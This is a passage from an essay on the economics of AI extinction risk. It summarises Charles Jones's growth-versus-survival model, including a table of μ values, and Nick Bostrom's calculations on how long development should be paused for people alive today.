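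Governments could still give some weight to concern about later generations. Many citizens would pay a little to protect people who don't exist yet, just as they pay to protect whales they will never see. A government could count that willingness to pay as a reason to fund measures such as shelters, which might save too few present citizens to justify their cost but could allow humanity to recover from a catastrophe.

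### Jones on growth against survival

AI could also bring benefits, and a calculation that includes only its dangers will always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can choose how long to use it.

Another year of use gives them 10 percent more consumption from then on, at a 1 percent risk of losing everything. This is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes that it is worth about six times as much at American incomes today. As people get richer, they gain less from extra money and have more to lose by dying, so eventually they should stop. When they should stop depends on μ, the number that British officials use to measure how quickly extra money loses value:

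| μ | Years of use | Total risk of extinction | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 times today's |
| 1.25 | 13 | 13% | 3.8 times |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 times |

Jones discusses μ values of 1 and 2, and the middle row puts Freeman and Groom's recommended value into his formula. Raising μ from 1 to 1.25 adds less than half a percentage point to the discount rate in the Ramsey formula, but in Jones's formula it cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from a third to about an eighth. The model is too sensitive to rely on for an exact answer, but it shows that people who agree about both the danger and the growth can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

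If AI also cured diseases, people in the model would accept much greater risks, because they would be weighing one risk of death against another rather than against money. The model also assumes that people can stop whenever they choose, which contradicts the closing-window argument.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones reaches a conclusion close to Shulman and Thornley's. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to fight Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of the population. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar effort could be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations. This again depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk.

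### Bostrom on people who will die anyway

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for putting safety far ahead of speed. He calculated that if all future lives counted equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead considers what would be best for people who are already alive, nearly all of whom will die within a century if nothing changes. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease.

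Suppose a person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, it might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. The person gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

Discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lowers the acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 31 percent, because 40 years are then worth about 23 years today and 1,400 years only about 33. Discounting makes people more cautious here because most of the benefit is further away than the danger, although it usually makes them care less about a distant disaster.

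The result also depends on superintelligence greatly extending lives. If it added only 20 healthy years, the acceptable risk without discounting would be one in three. A person who wants to see his grandchildren grow up may also reasonably refuse to gamble the next 40 years for a small chance of many centuries.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that companies should simply go as fast as they can. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". About 62 million people die every year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If the risk of disaster is 20 percent, a year's delay saves more of today's people than it costs once it reduces the risk below

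1 − 0.8/0.9925 ≈ 19.4 percent.

A year of good safety research might well achieve that. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a short pause passes this test even if we count only people alive today. A pause of fifty years would almost certainly fail it, because most adults alive today would be dead before it ended.
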